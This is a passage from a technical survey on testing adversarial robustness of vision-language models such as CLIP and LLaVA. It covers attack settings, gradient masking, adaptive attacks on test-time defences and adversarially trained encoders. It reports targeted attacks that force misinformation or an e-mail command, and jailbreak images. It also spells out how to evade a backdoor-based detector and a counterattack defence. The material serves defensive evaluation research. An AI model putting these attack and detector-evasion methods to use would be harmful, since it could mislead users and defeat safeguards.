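| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 0.2 |

The FARE encoder keeps about half of its accuracy at the perturbation budget ε it was trained for and almost none at four times that budget. Both figures are correct, but they measure robustness to perturbations of different sizes, not the quality of the attack. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its ε.

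### Iterations and step size

With K iterations and a step size of α, PGD can move a colour value by at most Kα, so it can cross the whole box, from one limit to the other, only if Kα ≥ 2ε. In their adversarial training, Waseda and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255 at a budget of 4/255, which is enough because 10/255 is more than the required 8/255. If a tester raises ε to 16/255 and leaves the other settings alone, a run that starts from the original picture can change each value by only 10/255 of the allowed 16/255. The score then stops falling as ε rises, and the model seems to withstand large perturbations that the attack never reached.

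Longer steps solve that problem but can overshoot peaks in the loss. Croce and Hein tried PGD with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε on four adversarially trained classifiers. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did at any of these sizes, even when both attacks had only 25 iterations. In their larger comparison, the best fixed step size varied between models, so one that works well against one defence may work poorly against another.

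The number of iterations matters a great deal when the attacker wants one particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with the undefended CLIP encoder at 2/255, first with 10,000 iterations of APGD and then with 500. The table shows how many of 25 pictures produced the complete target string.

| Target string | 500 iterations | 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| A command to send an e-mail, written as code | 7 | 25 |
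| A claim that vaccines are dangerous, with a web link | 11 | 25 |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 13 | 25 |
| An instruction to visit a web link | 14 | 25 |
| "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing" | 19 | 25 |
| "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" | 25 | 25 |
| All strings | 59.3% | 100% |

The undefended model resists none of the attacks, but someone who stopped at 500 iterations would have concluded that it resists two in five. The code and the web links were probably harder because they contain tokens that a language model would hardly ever write in a caption.

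At a budget of 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for every target string and every picture. A larger budget allows more images that produce the target string, so a rough search is more likely to find one. Short runs are therefore most misleading at small budgets, where the perturbation is hardest to see. Similarly, if a robust encoder makes successful images rarer without removing them, finding one takes a longer search, and a short test overstates the encoder's benefit.

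### Loss and restarts

The loss determines which direction the search takes. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu, with a clean accuracy of 90.3%, Croce and Hein ran APGD at 8/255 with three losses, using 100 iterations per run:

| Loss | Runs per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 71.4% |
| Untargeted DLR | 5 | 49.4% |
| Targeted DLR | 9 | 37.5% |

Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7%. The rows also differ in the number of runs, so the loss does not explain the whole drop, but random restarts alone rarely have an effect this large on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

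Something similar happened with a defence for CLIP. Waseda and colleagues tested five methods of adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, once with ten steps of PGD and once with a Carlini-Wagner attack (apparently the margin loss with a fixed budget). These are average robust accuracies over 16 datasets, in per cent:

| Method | PGD, ten steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| TGA-ZSR | 15.81 | 0.16 |
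| TeCoA | 24.13 | 23.31 |
| PMG-AFT | 25.48 | 24.63 |
| FARE | 25.55 | 23.44 |
| QT-AFT | 30.14 | 25.21 |

TGA-ZSR, which adds an objective based on the model's attention to training on class labels, lost practically all of its robustness, falling to 0.16%. The other four methods lost between 1 and 5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the PGD test covered the full datasets while the Carlini-Wagner test apparently used samples, and the number of Carlini-Wagner iterations is unknown. Still, sampling can't explain why only one method fell so far.

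The same defence, TGA-ZSR, also kept 10.3% accuracy under the two APGD attacks that Waseda and colleagues call AutoAttack, far more than under Carlini-Wagner. It would be strange for APGD to be so much weaker. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, because clean accuracy on one dataset, Caltech101, is 15.1% in the AutoAttack results and 78.6% in the Carlini-Wagner results.

The choice between these losses has mattered less so far for models that write text. Malik and colleagues got similar scores when they attacked an adversarially trained LLaVA at 8/255 with APGD and two versions of Carlini-Wagner.

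Restarts give the same search another chance. If one run from a random start breaks a certain picture with probability p, then R independent runs break it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

If each run has a probability p = 10% of succeeding, at least one run succeeds 65% of the time with ten runs and 96% of the time with thirty. When the gradient is exactly zero, p = 0 and more runs don't help. Restarts can therefore make up for an unlucky start but not for an unsuitable loss.

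Square Attack relies heavily on chance, so restarts can help it a lot, as they did on Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous network. For gradient attacks on classifiers, changing the target class on each run usually helps more than changing the starting point.

### The number of reference answers

An attack on a single reference answer can raise the loss and still leave the model with an answer that earns credit, such as "dark red" instead of "red". A larger budget does not necessarily help, because the loss only pushes the model away from "red".

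Malik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They attacked LLaVA with the undefended CLIP encoder on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, using one APGD run against one answer. Accuracy was 28.40% at 4/255 and 26.34% at 8/255, so doubling the budget lowered it by only about two points. APGD-Ensemble reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0. Every question therefore had a perturbation within the budget that made the model give an answer with no credit, and the single run failed to find one for more than a quarter of the questions.

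(APGD-Ensemble also adds single-precision and targeted runs, so the extra references are not solely responsible for its lower scores.)

### Numerical precision

Half precision can weaken an attack. Waseda and colleagues say that attacks in single precision are "significantly stronger", though they give no figures for the difference. They used single precision for all their evaluations.

One cause is that small gradients become zero. Suppose the average entry of the gradient is 0.0002 when the model is unsure of its answer. If the model is 99.99% certain, the factor 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient shrinks that entry to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the entry rounds to zero and the signed step doesn't change that colour value. Single precision goes down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the entry stays nonzero and keeps its sign. Multiplying the loss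 by a large constant before the backward pass also helps, because it makes every entry larger without changing its sign.

APGD has a further weakness in half precision, because it compares losses to decide when to halve its step size. Between 16 and 32, half-precision numbers are 1/64 (about 0.016) apart. If the summed loss over a caption rises from 20.000 to 20.005, the computer stores both values as 20, and APGD counts the step as a failure. If this happens on more than a quarter of the steps between two checkpoints, APGD halves the step size too early. Computing the loss in single precision avoids this, even if the rest of the model runs in half precision.

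Both effects are worst when the attack progresses slowly, as it typically does near the end of a run and against robust models. An attack that succeeds in half precision also counts only if the model gives the wrong answer at the precision its users run.

### Whole attacks compared

Two studies compared complete attacks at the same budget. In the first, Schlarmann and colleagues ran their pipeline and Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 attack on OpenFlamingo, using 200 pictures from COCO and 200 from VQAv2. COCO results are CIDEr scores, and VQAv2 results are percentage accuracies.

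| | Undefended CLIP, 2/255 | Undefended CLIP, 4/255 | FARE⁴, 2/255 | FARE⁴, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2023 attack | 5.7 | 2.9 | 67.9 | 55.6 |
| COCO, ensemble | 1.3 | 1.1 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| VQAv2, 2023 attack | 6.9 | 6.5 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| VQAv2, ensemble | 4.6 | 4.1 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

On COCO, the ensemble lowered FARE⁴'s score more at 2/255 than the older attack did at 4/255. Any image allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so FARE⁴'s score of 55.6 under the older attack at 4/255 was at least 25 points too high.

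The older attack ran entirely in single precision and took nearly eight times as long, but this did not make up for attacking only one reference. But the comparison changes several settings at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each one.

On the undefended model, the two attacks seem almost equally good. Both bring the COCO score close to zero, and they differ by only 4.4 points at 2/255, compared with 37.5 for FARE⁴. Breaking an undefended model is therefore a poor test of an attack, because it shows that the code works but not that the search is good enough for a model whose adversarial images are harder to find.

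(The VQAv2 figures need some caution. In the main results of Schlarmann and colleagues, on 500 pictures, undefended OpenFlamingo scored 0.0 at 4/255 instead of 4.1. That is too large a difference to put down to the choice of pictures, so the two tests probably did not use exactly the same pipeline.)

Malik and colleagues made the second comparison, on LLaVA. The caption scores are averages over two datasets, and the question-answering (VQA) scores over four.

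| | One APGD run, 4/255 | One APGD run, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP, captions | 9.58 | 5.06 | 1.09 |
| Undefended CLIP, VQA | 14.04 | 12.48 | 0 |
| FARE⁴, captions | 55.00 | 38.98 | 13.03 |
| FARE⁴, VQA | 30.93 | 25.92 | 14.19 |

For FARE⁴, doubling the budget of the single run to 8/255 lowered the caption score by 16 points, and switching to the ensemble at that budget lowered it by another 26. In question answering, the drops were 5 and 12 points. Changing the search therefore lowered scores more than doubling ε did, although papers always state ε and often describe the search only in an appendix.

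A weak attack can also hide the difference between a defended and an undefended model. On VQAv2 at 8/255, one APGD run left undefended CLIP with 26.34% accuracy and an encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet with 25.66%. Under APGD-Ensemble, the undefended model fell to 0% and the adversarially trained one to 13.18%.

A weak attack can also understate how much a defence helps. Malik and colleagues took a LLaVA with a robust encoder and adversarially trained the projection and the language model as well. Under one APGD run at 8/255, this raised average VQA accuracy from 32.5% to 34.0%, which seems too small a gain to justify the extra training. Under APGD-Ensemble, the gain was larger, from 25.9% to 30.2%.

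Earlier research, using a single APGD run, found that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the picture may contain an attack, made undefended models more robust. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with APGD-Ensemble, these changes brought only marginal gains for the undefended model.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results show that an attack missed adversarial images, or at least make this likely. An attack can also miss them without producing any of these results.

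If the loss is still rising at the last iteration, the run was too short. For PGD, a plot of loss against iterations is enough to check this. For APGD, a flat end to the curve is weaker evidence that the run was long enough, because the attack keeps reducing its step size, so the loss tends to level off towards the end of any run. A better test is to repeat the attack with ten times as many iterations, which also gives APGD a longer period of large steps, and see whether the score falls.

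Another sign of a weak attack is robust accuracy that stays high at a very large budget. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can move every colour value to 128, turning every picture into the same grey rectangle. A classifier without random components gives all these rectangles the same label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can be no higher than 10%. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, and robust accuracy should be zero unless the model ignores its input. A tester who measures accuracy above these limits can conclude that the attack has failed without knowing anything about the defence.

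Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA against jailbreak images, which make a model comply with harmful requests. They used an attack by Qi and colleagues and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts succeeded.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The attack had no success against TeCoA⁴ at 32/255, eight times the budget used to train the encoder. Yet APGD at only 4/255 reduced the same encoder's ImageNet classification accuracy from 75.2% to 44.3%. It is more likely that the first attack searches poorly on robust encoders than that they withstand such large changes. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

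A curve can also be flat because the model does no better than chance even without an attack. On the tissue images of PCAM, the FARE⁴ encoder had an accuracy of 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% at both 2/255 and 4/255. PCAM has two classes, so this is chance level. The encoder probably gave nearly every picture the same label, which would leave an attack little to change. The slight rise is possible because the clean figure covers the whole dataset, while the attacked figures cover 1,000 pictures. Checking the predicted labels would distinguish such a model from a robust one.

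If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, that is another sign that the white-box attack is too weak, and AutoAttack checks for it automatically. The cause can be a badly chosen loss rather than misleading gradients. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 48.0% under Square Attack, which is black-box. APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it further, to 41.2%.

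Finally, a measured score that rises with the budget can be a sign of a weak attack, because the true score cannot rise. Malik and colleagues tested undefended CLIP on TextVQA with one APGD run at each budget, and it scored 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. With 500 questions, the difference of 0.32 points is equivalent to fewer than two fully correct answers, so it may be sampling noise if the two tests used different questions. If they used the same ones, the run at 8/255 must have missed perturbations that the run at 4/255 found. The score of zero under APGD-Ensemble is much better evidence that the single run was weak.

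A tester can keep the score from rising with the budget by starting the 8/255 attack from the adversarial images found at 4/255 and keeping the worse of the two answers for each image. Starting there also avoids repeating the search for those perturbations.

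## Why can a defence look robust when it is not?

A defence can raise measured robust accuracy either by removing adversarial images from within the perturbation budget or by making the attack fail to find the ones that remain. In the second case, a better search can still find them.

Gradient masking is a common way for a search to fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other one partly. Some of the defences contained a step with no useful derivative, and some were random. Others ran a long computation, often an optimisation of their own, through which the gradient vanished or exploded. (Very large logits, as in Pang and colleagues' network, have a similar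 effect.)

### Steps without a useful derivative

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the model. A slight change to a value usually doesn't change the rounded result, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, every entry of the gradient is then zero too, and PGD stays at its starting point.

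Adversarial images still exist with the defence in place. With a budget of 4, an attacker can raise a value of 118 to 122, which then rounds to 128 instead of 112, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 16. A value of 114 rounds to 112 with or without the attack. If the attacker raises every value by 4, about a quarter of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 16, so the average rise is still 4, the same as without the defence.

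Athalye and colleagues got around such steps with a substitute backward pass, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass, so the loss is correct. In the backward pass, a smooth function that behaves similarly takes the place of the troublesome step. Rounding returns a value close to its input, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that the step does nothing. With g for the defence's step and f for the model, the attack uses

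∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), computed at z = g(x)

Some of the resulting signs will be wrong, and the attack may need more iterations. But the attacker can tell whether the attack is working, because the loss is computed on the real defence.

### Randomness

Other defences add noise to the picture, or crop and resize it at random, each time the model runs. The attacker can't know which random draw the user will get, so the sensible aim is to raise the average loss over all draws. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which AutoAttack's randomised version also uses, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

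∇ₓ E[L(f(x + r))] = E[∇ₓL(f(x + r))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(x + rᵢ))

Here r is the random noise, and r₁ to rₙ are n separate draws of it.

The number of draws matters a great deal. Suppose that a gradient entry averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution. If all the entries are like this one, a single signed step does as follows:

| Draws averaged | Signs that are right | Share of the possible gain in loss |
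|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 16% |
| 20 | 67% | 35% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

A long attack does better than this because errors from different steps partly cancel. Liu and colleagues used four draws to test their prompt defence for CLIP, and Croce and Hein used 20 for randomised classifiers. Each draw requires another forward and backward pass, so testers are tempted to use few, especially when each pass goes through a large language model. Repeating the test with more draws shows whether the gradient was still too noisy.

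Randomness can also give some real protection. If the best attack image within the budget fools the model on only 30% of draws, the model answers correctly on the other 70%, and averaging over more draws will not change that. It is hard for a tester to tell this case from one in which the attack used too few draws.

### Optimisation inside the defence

Some defences run a search that changes the picture to try to undo an attack before the model classifies it. The final answer then depends on the original picture through every step of that search, so an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to differentiate through all the steps. Because the steps themselves use gradients, this requires second derivatives.

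A long search also multiplies the gradient by a factor at every step. Over 20 steps, halving the gradient each time makes it about a million times smaller, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes it more than 3,000 times larger.

The attacker can often skip all this. The search usually changes the picture only a little, so the substitute from the rounding example also works. The attacker computes the gradient at the corrected picture and applies it to the original. When the defence takes signed steps, as PGD does, exact differentiation gives practically the same gradient, because the sign function is flat and the correction adds nothing to the derivative.

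### Attacks designed for one defence

EOT and the substitute backward pass help in building an adaptive attack, but they don't guarantee a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) broke thirteen published defences, all of which their developers had already tried to test adaptively. By then, researchers knew that they should attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they worked. They still did it badly, understandably, because people who design a defence are rarely the most motivated to break it.

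An adaptive test is more convincing when the attack's loss covers the whole defence rather than only part of it. The search also needs to be long enough, for the same reasons as with any other attack.

Test-time defences act on the picture or the question while the model is in use. They are attractive for CLIP and LLaVA because they avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training and often reduce accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. But they typically use random noise and small optimisations, which are common causes of gradient masking.

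### Test-time counterattacks on CLIP

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, turned an attack into a defence. They found that weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture unusually little, while stronger noise moves it a lot. They call this "false stability" and use it to decide which pictures need treatment:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the picture and measure how far its embedding moves, as a share of the embedding's length.
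2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the picture as clean and classify it with the noise left in.
3. Otherwise, run two steps of PGD that push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, with a budget of 4/255.
4. Take a weighted average of the perturbations from the different stages, add it to the picture, and classify the result. The random start gets a weight of 1.6%, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%.

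The encoder's weights and the class sentences do not change. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets, in per cent. The attack is ten steps of PGD at 1/255. For comparison, Xing and colleagues trained their own TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE encoders on a small version of ImageNet.

| | No attack | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 61.51 | 2.70 |
| Random noise only | 61.61 | 3.86 |
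| Counterattack | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 26.54 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 28.76 |
| FARE | 51.02 | 20.00 |

The counterattack seems to beat adversarial training on both counts. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, it raised robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%.

The attacker in these tests has CLIP's weights and gradients but does not know about the counterattack. PGD therefore attacks plain CLIP, and the defence then processes the finished adversarial image. A fine-tuned encoder has no hidden step, so the same PGD run attacks the whole system. The 39.17% and the 28.76% come from attackers with different knowledge, so comparing them can't show that the counterattack is more robust than the fine-tuned encoder.

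Xing and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks circumvented test-time defences on ordinary classifiers, and their supplement describes an adaptive attack on their own method. The attack approximates the counterattack with a single step and raises the classification loss of the result. They write that an attacker using it "may break the counterattacks", but they give no results for it.

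That attack also leaves out the 20% rule, which could be an easier target. If an attacker makes an image whose embedding moves by more than 20% under noise, the defence adds only the noise, and noise alone left robust accuracy at 3.86%. In another experiment, lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% meant that most attacked images received no counterattack, and robust accuracy fell from 39.17% to 4.56%. An attacker can't change the threshold but can add a term to the loss that rewards movement under noise. It remains to be tested how many images can both move by more than 20% under noise and keep their wrong label.

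The tools described above also suggest an attack on the complete defence:

1. Draw the random noise and run the counterattack on the current picture, exactly as the user would.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the counterattacked picture, and use it as the gradient for the current one.
3. Repeat this for 20 or more draws and average the gradients.
4. Take a signed step, project, clip, and start again.

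### A backdoor as a detector

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more elaborate test-time defence for CLIP. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a certain way when the input contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but here the defender plants one for adversarial images to set off.

The trigger comes from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and their PGD versions. Wang and colleagues measured how the attack shifts the activations inside one layer of the image encoder, on average, and kept the part of this shift that lies in directions where clean pictures have little activity. Call the result t, and let y be a direction in the layer's output that clean pictures also rarely use. The edit to the layer's weight matrix W is

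W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

When the input is t, the edited layer adds exactly y to its old output. For other inputs, it adds y scaled in proportion to the input's activation along t. Since t has length 5 and y has length 40, the added response is 8 times the activation along t. It is 0.8 for a clean picture with an activation of 0.1, and 4 for an attacked picture with an activation of 0.5.

The defence flags a picture if its total response along y is at least 1.93, a threshold that 95% of clean calibration pictures fall below. It then corrects flagged pictures with three signed steps. The first two push the embedding away from where it was, much as the counterattack does, and the third pulls the activations towards those typical of clean pictures.

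Wang and colleagues' defence raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% against ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Seven other test-time defences scored between 11.0% and 51.2% in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues describe what the defender may do but don't say whether the attacker knows about the defences. One setting in their separate adaptive test amounts to plain PGD on the edited model, and it leaves 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as in the main comparison. This strongly suggests that when the main comparison tested their own defence, the attacker had the edited weights but ignored both the detector and the correction.

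The adaptive test does take the detector into account. It maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(p(x) − 1.93, 0)

where p(x) is the response that the detector reads. The second term is a penalty that applies only while the picture is over the threshold. These are the results on ImageNet, again with ten steps at 1/255:

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
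| Without the defence | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Knowing about the detector helped the attacker lower robust accuracy by up to 12.4 points. At β = 1, the attack puts too much weight on avoiding detection and too little on causing a wrong answer, as the rise in robust accuracy in the bottom row shows. Different pictures may need different values of β, so a tester should count a picture as broken if any value breaks it, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. Robust accuracy measured this way would be at most 27.2%.

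The adaptive loss also leaves out the correction, because it measures cross-entropy on the incoming picture rather than on the picture after the three signed steps. When the detector flags an image, the attack therefore succeeds only if the wrong label happens to survive the correction. Because the steps are signed, an attacker could take the gradient at the corrected picture instead. The 27.2% comes from an attack on only part of the defence, with only ten steps, so it is best read as an upper bound that may be far from the true value.

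Wang and colleagues gave no adaptive results for the other defences they compared, but they did run a stronger search on them. It carries the label AutoAttack, although it consists only of the targeted version of APGD, with 50 steps. They report averages for four groups of datasets, and weighting these by the number of datasets in each group gives the following figures for 4/255:

| Robust accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | Targeted APGD, 4/255 |
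|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor probe | 52.3% | 42.3% | 22.1% |
| R-TPT | 51.2% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| Anti-adversary | 34.4% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Test-time counterattack | 24.5% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Undefended CLIP | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

R-TPT adjusts CLIP's prompt for each picture and combines the model's answers for several altered copies of it. Anti-adversary changes the picture to strengthen the model's first answer. The backdoor probe narrowly beats R-TPT under PGD at 1/255 but trails it by more than 8 points in the last column, so the ranking depends on the attack.

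The counterattack's 0.3% is far below the 20.63% that Xing and colleagues measured at the same budget. Some of the difference comes from the set-up. The two groups apparently used different versions of CLIP, and Wang and colleagues report the same clean accuracies for the counterattack at both budgets, which suggests that they did not add counterattack steps at 4/255. They also tested it as a competitor to their own method. Still, within Wang and colleagues' own tests, changing the attack at 4/255 reduced the counterattack's accuracy from 8.5% to almost zero.

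Some scores for the backdoor probe are higher under attack than without one. On FGVCAircraft, a dataset of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 20.7% on clean pictures and 22.4% under PGD. On another version of CLIP, it rose from 17.1% to 19.8%. True accuracy on the same pictures can't rise under attack, so the increases are a clear sign that the attack was not optimising against the whole system. They may occur because PGD uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation then contains information about the label, which a correction that roughly reverses the perturbation could recover.

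### Noise and rewording for models that write text

Malik and colleagues tested a much simpler defence on LLaVA with the undefended CLIP encoder. They added uniform or Gaussian noise to every picture before the model processed it. To allow for an attacker who expects noise, they combined APGD-Ensemble with EOT, averaging the loss over several noisy copies drawn from a range that covered the noise used in the test. Even against this attack, the defence raised scores on captions and questions from near zero to levels comparable with those of adversarially trained encoders, and clean scores hardly fell.

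Noise helps because it moves the visual features of attacked pictures part of the way back towards those of clean pictures before they reach the language model. It raised the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise added little on the most robust model tested, where the similarity was already high.

Malik and colleagues nevertheless write that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers with less knowledge. Surviving one EOT attack, which averages over the noise, is better evidence than most test-time defences offer. But EOT can fail if it uses too few draws or iterations, and an attacker who knows the model and the noise range can increase both.

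Their noise measurements also seem to conflict with those of Xing and colleagues. On LLaVA, noise moved the features of attacked pictures much further than those of clean pictures, whereas on CLIP it moved them less until the noise became strong. The models, attacks and noise levels differ, so both findings may be right. A detector that relies on one pattern could then fail against an attack that produces the other.

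Another easy defence is to change the question instead of the picture, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) proposed. Malik and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt change: warning that the picture may be adversarial, stating that it is, and putting a random string or a random sentence before the question. These gave undefended models only marginal gains under APGD-Ensemble. Models with robust encoders did benefit, so the prompts may be a useful addition to adversarial training but can't replace it.

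*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) extends rewording. A language model paraphrases the user's question several times and splits each version into questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The vision-language model answers them all, and a vote or another language model combines the answers. The method needs no access to weights, so it also works on closed models.

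Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker with full access to the model's architecture and parameters. However, the loss in their attack formula uses the original question and the model without the paraphrasing, so this attacker knows nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could also write paraphrases and raise the average loss over all of them. Xu and colleagues average over wordings in the same way in their own procedure, which they call "Expectation over Text Transformations", after EOT.

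For a model like LLaVA, the attacker may not need the paraphrases, because the image encoder processes the picture without the question and so gives the same output for every wording. An attack that pushes the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original damages the information that all the answers depend on. Splitting the question into simple facts can help only if the damaged embedding still contains those facts.

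### What can a hidden defence claim?

Defenders can reply that real attackers often don't know which defence they face. Someone who downloads a public model, runs a standard attack on it and uploads the result may not know that a company adds noise to every picture. Adding noise takes almost no compute, so it is worth doing if it stops careless attackers. Malik and colleagues make a claim of this kind for noise, and Xing and colleagues state explicitly what their attacker does not know.

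A defence may fairly assume that the attacker doesn't know its random noise, because a user can draw new noise for every picture and nobody can predict it. The method itself is harder to hide, especially after its developers have published the paper and the code. If security depends on the method being unknown, one leak removes that security everywhere the defence is used.

Wang and colleagues found that the test-time counterattack takes about 34 milliseconds per picture on a single consumer graphics card, ten times as long as plain CLIP. An adaptive attack with 100 iterations and 20 draws would run the counterattack 2,000 times per picture, which would take a little over a minute. That would hardly hinder an informed attacker who needs one adversarial image, though it would slow down an attacker who needs a million.

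Even against an attacker who ignores the defence, the benefit may be small. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA's captions for 100 photographs at 16/255, using M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which others had designed for closed models. A language model scored how well the captions kept their meaning, on a scale where the undefended model gets 100 on clean pictures. The backdoor probe raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 under M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under FOA-Attack. The counterattack raised the scores less, and a third test-time defence, ET3, lowered both.

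A claim about a hidden defence can therefore be legitimate if it specifies the attacker. For example, a paper could claim that its defence raises accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% against ten steps of PGD at 1/255 by an attacker who does not know of it. An adaptive attack can't refute this, because the claim doesn't cover attackers who know of the defence. Showing that the defence stops all uninformed attackers would take more evidence than ten steps of PGD, since such an attacker could still run a longer search with a better loss.

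## How robust are current models under strong attacks?

The defences that are most robust to strong attacks adversarially train the image encoder. The main methods differ in the loss they minimise, and the loss determines whether the new encoder fits into an existing model such as LLaVA.

### The TeCoA and FARE losses

TeCoA treats CLIP as a classifier. For a picture x of class y, it adjusts the encoder φ to minimise

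max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tᵧ))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) )

The inner part is the wrong-class attack on CLIP. The text encoder ψ doesn't change, and the sentences tₖ name the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Schlarmann and colleagues argue that the TeCoA loss protects only the similarities with its 1,000 training sentences, so training can distort other features the encoder had learned. Waseda and colleagues measured the effect on clean pictures. Their TeCoA encoder classified 63.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 50.6% for their FARE encoder. On pictures of car models, however, TeCoA reached 12.6% and FARE 39.5%. Across 16 datasets outside ImageNet, FARE averaged 50.3% and TeCoA 43.3%.

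The second problem is that TeCoA's loss depends only on cosines, so training can change the embedding lengths that LLaVA relies on. Retraining the part of LLaVA that connects the encoder to the language model would fix this, but not the first problem.

FARE uses no class names at all. With φ₀ for the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, its loss for a picture is

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

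The new encoder has to map every attacked version of a picture close to where the old encoder put the clean one. The clean picture is one of the allowed z, so the same loss also keeps clean embeddings close to where they were. If L(x) is 0.04, for instance, every embedding of the picture, clean or attacked, lies within 0.2 of the original. FARE can replace CLIP in a finished model because the projection and the language model still receive nearly the vectors they were trained on, with the same lengths.

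This argument has gaps. Training only approximates the maximum, so the true L(x) may be higher than the measured one. The loss also leaves out the patch vectors that LLaVA uses, so it can't guarantee that the swap will work in LLaVA. The swap does work in practice. When Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE² into LLaVA-1.5 and trained nothing else, the clean COCO score fell from 115.5 to 109.9, compared with 98.4 for TeCoA².

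The training takes about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training, even with ten attack steps per picture. It makes two passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures, whereas the original made 32 passes over 400 million.

### Scores at 8/255

Malik and colleagues have published a broad comparison of robust encoders in LLaVA-1.5 under APGD-Ensemble. Besides CLIP and FARE⁴, they tested several other kinds of encoder:

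- Sim-CLIP⁴ is another fine-tuned CLIP. Like FARE, it needs no labels and stays close to CLIP's original embeddings.
- ViT-B/16 is a classifier with adversarial training on ImageNet only.
- AdvXLCLIP encoders went through adversarial training from the start, on pairs of pictures and texts from the web, in the style of CLIP.
- AdvXL encoders had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

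The final letters L, H and G stand for increasing model sizes. Each cell shows the score without an attack, followed by the score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, on 500 images per dataset. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and the others are VQA accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 / 1.6 | 79.4 / 0.5 | 56.3 / 0 | 42.9 / 0 |
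| FARE⁴ | 108.7 / 17.9 | 66.4 / 8.2 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 31.0 / 5.7 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 106.8 / 15.0 | 64.5 / 7.4 | 53.0 / 12.8 | 24.9 / 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.3 / 11.3 | 31.3 / 3.2 | 45.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 / 43.9 | 59.5 / 22.0 | 51.2 / 23.0 | 21.0 / 8.1 |
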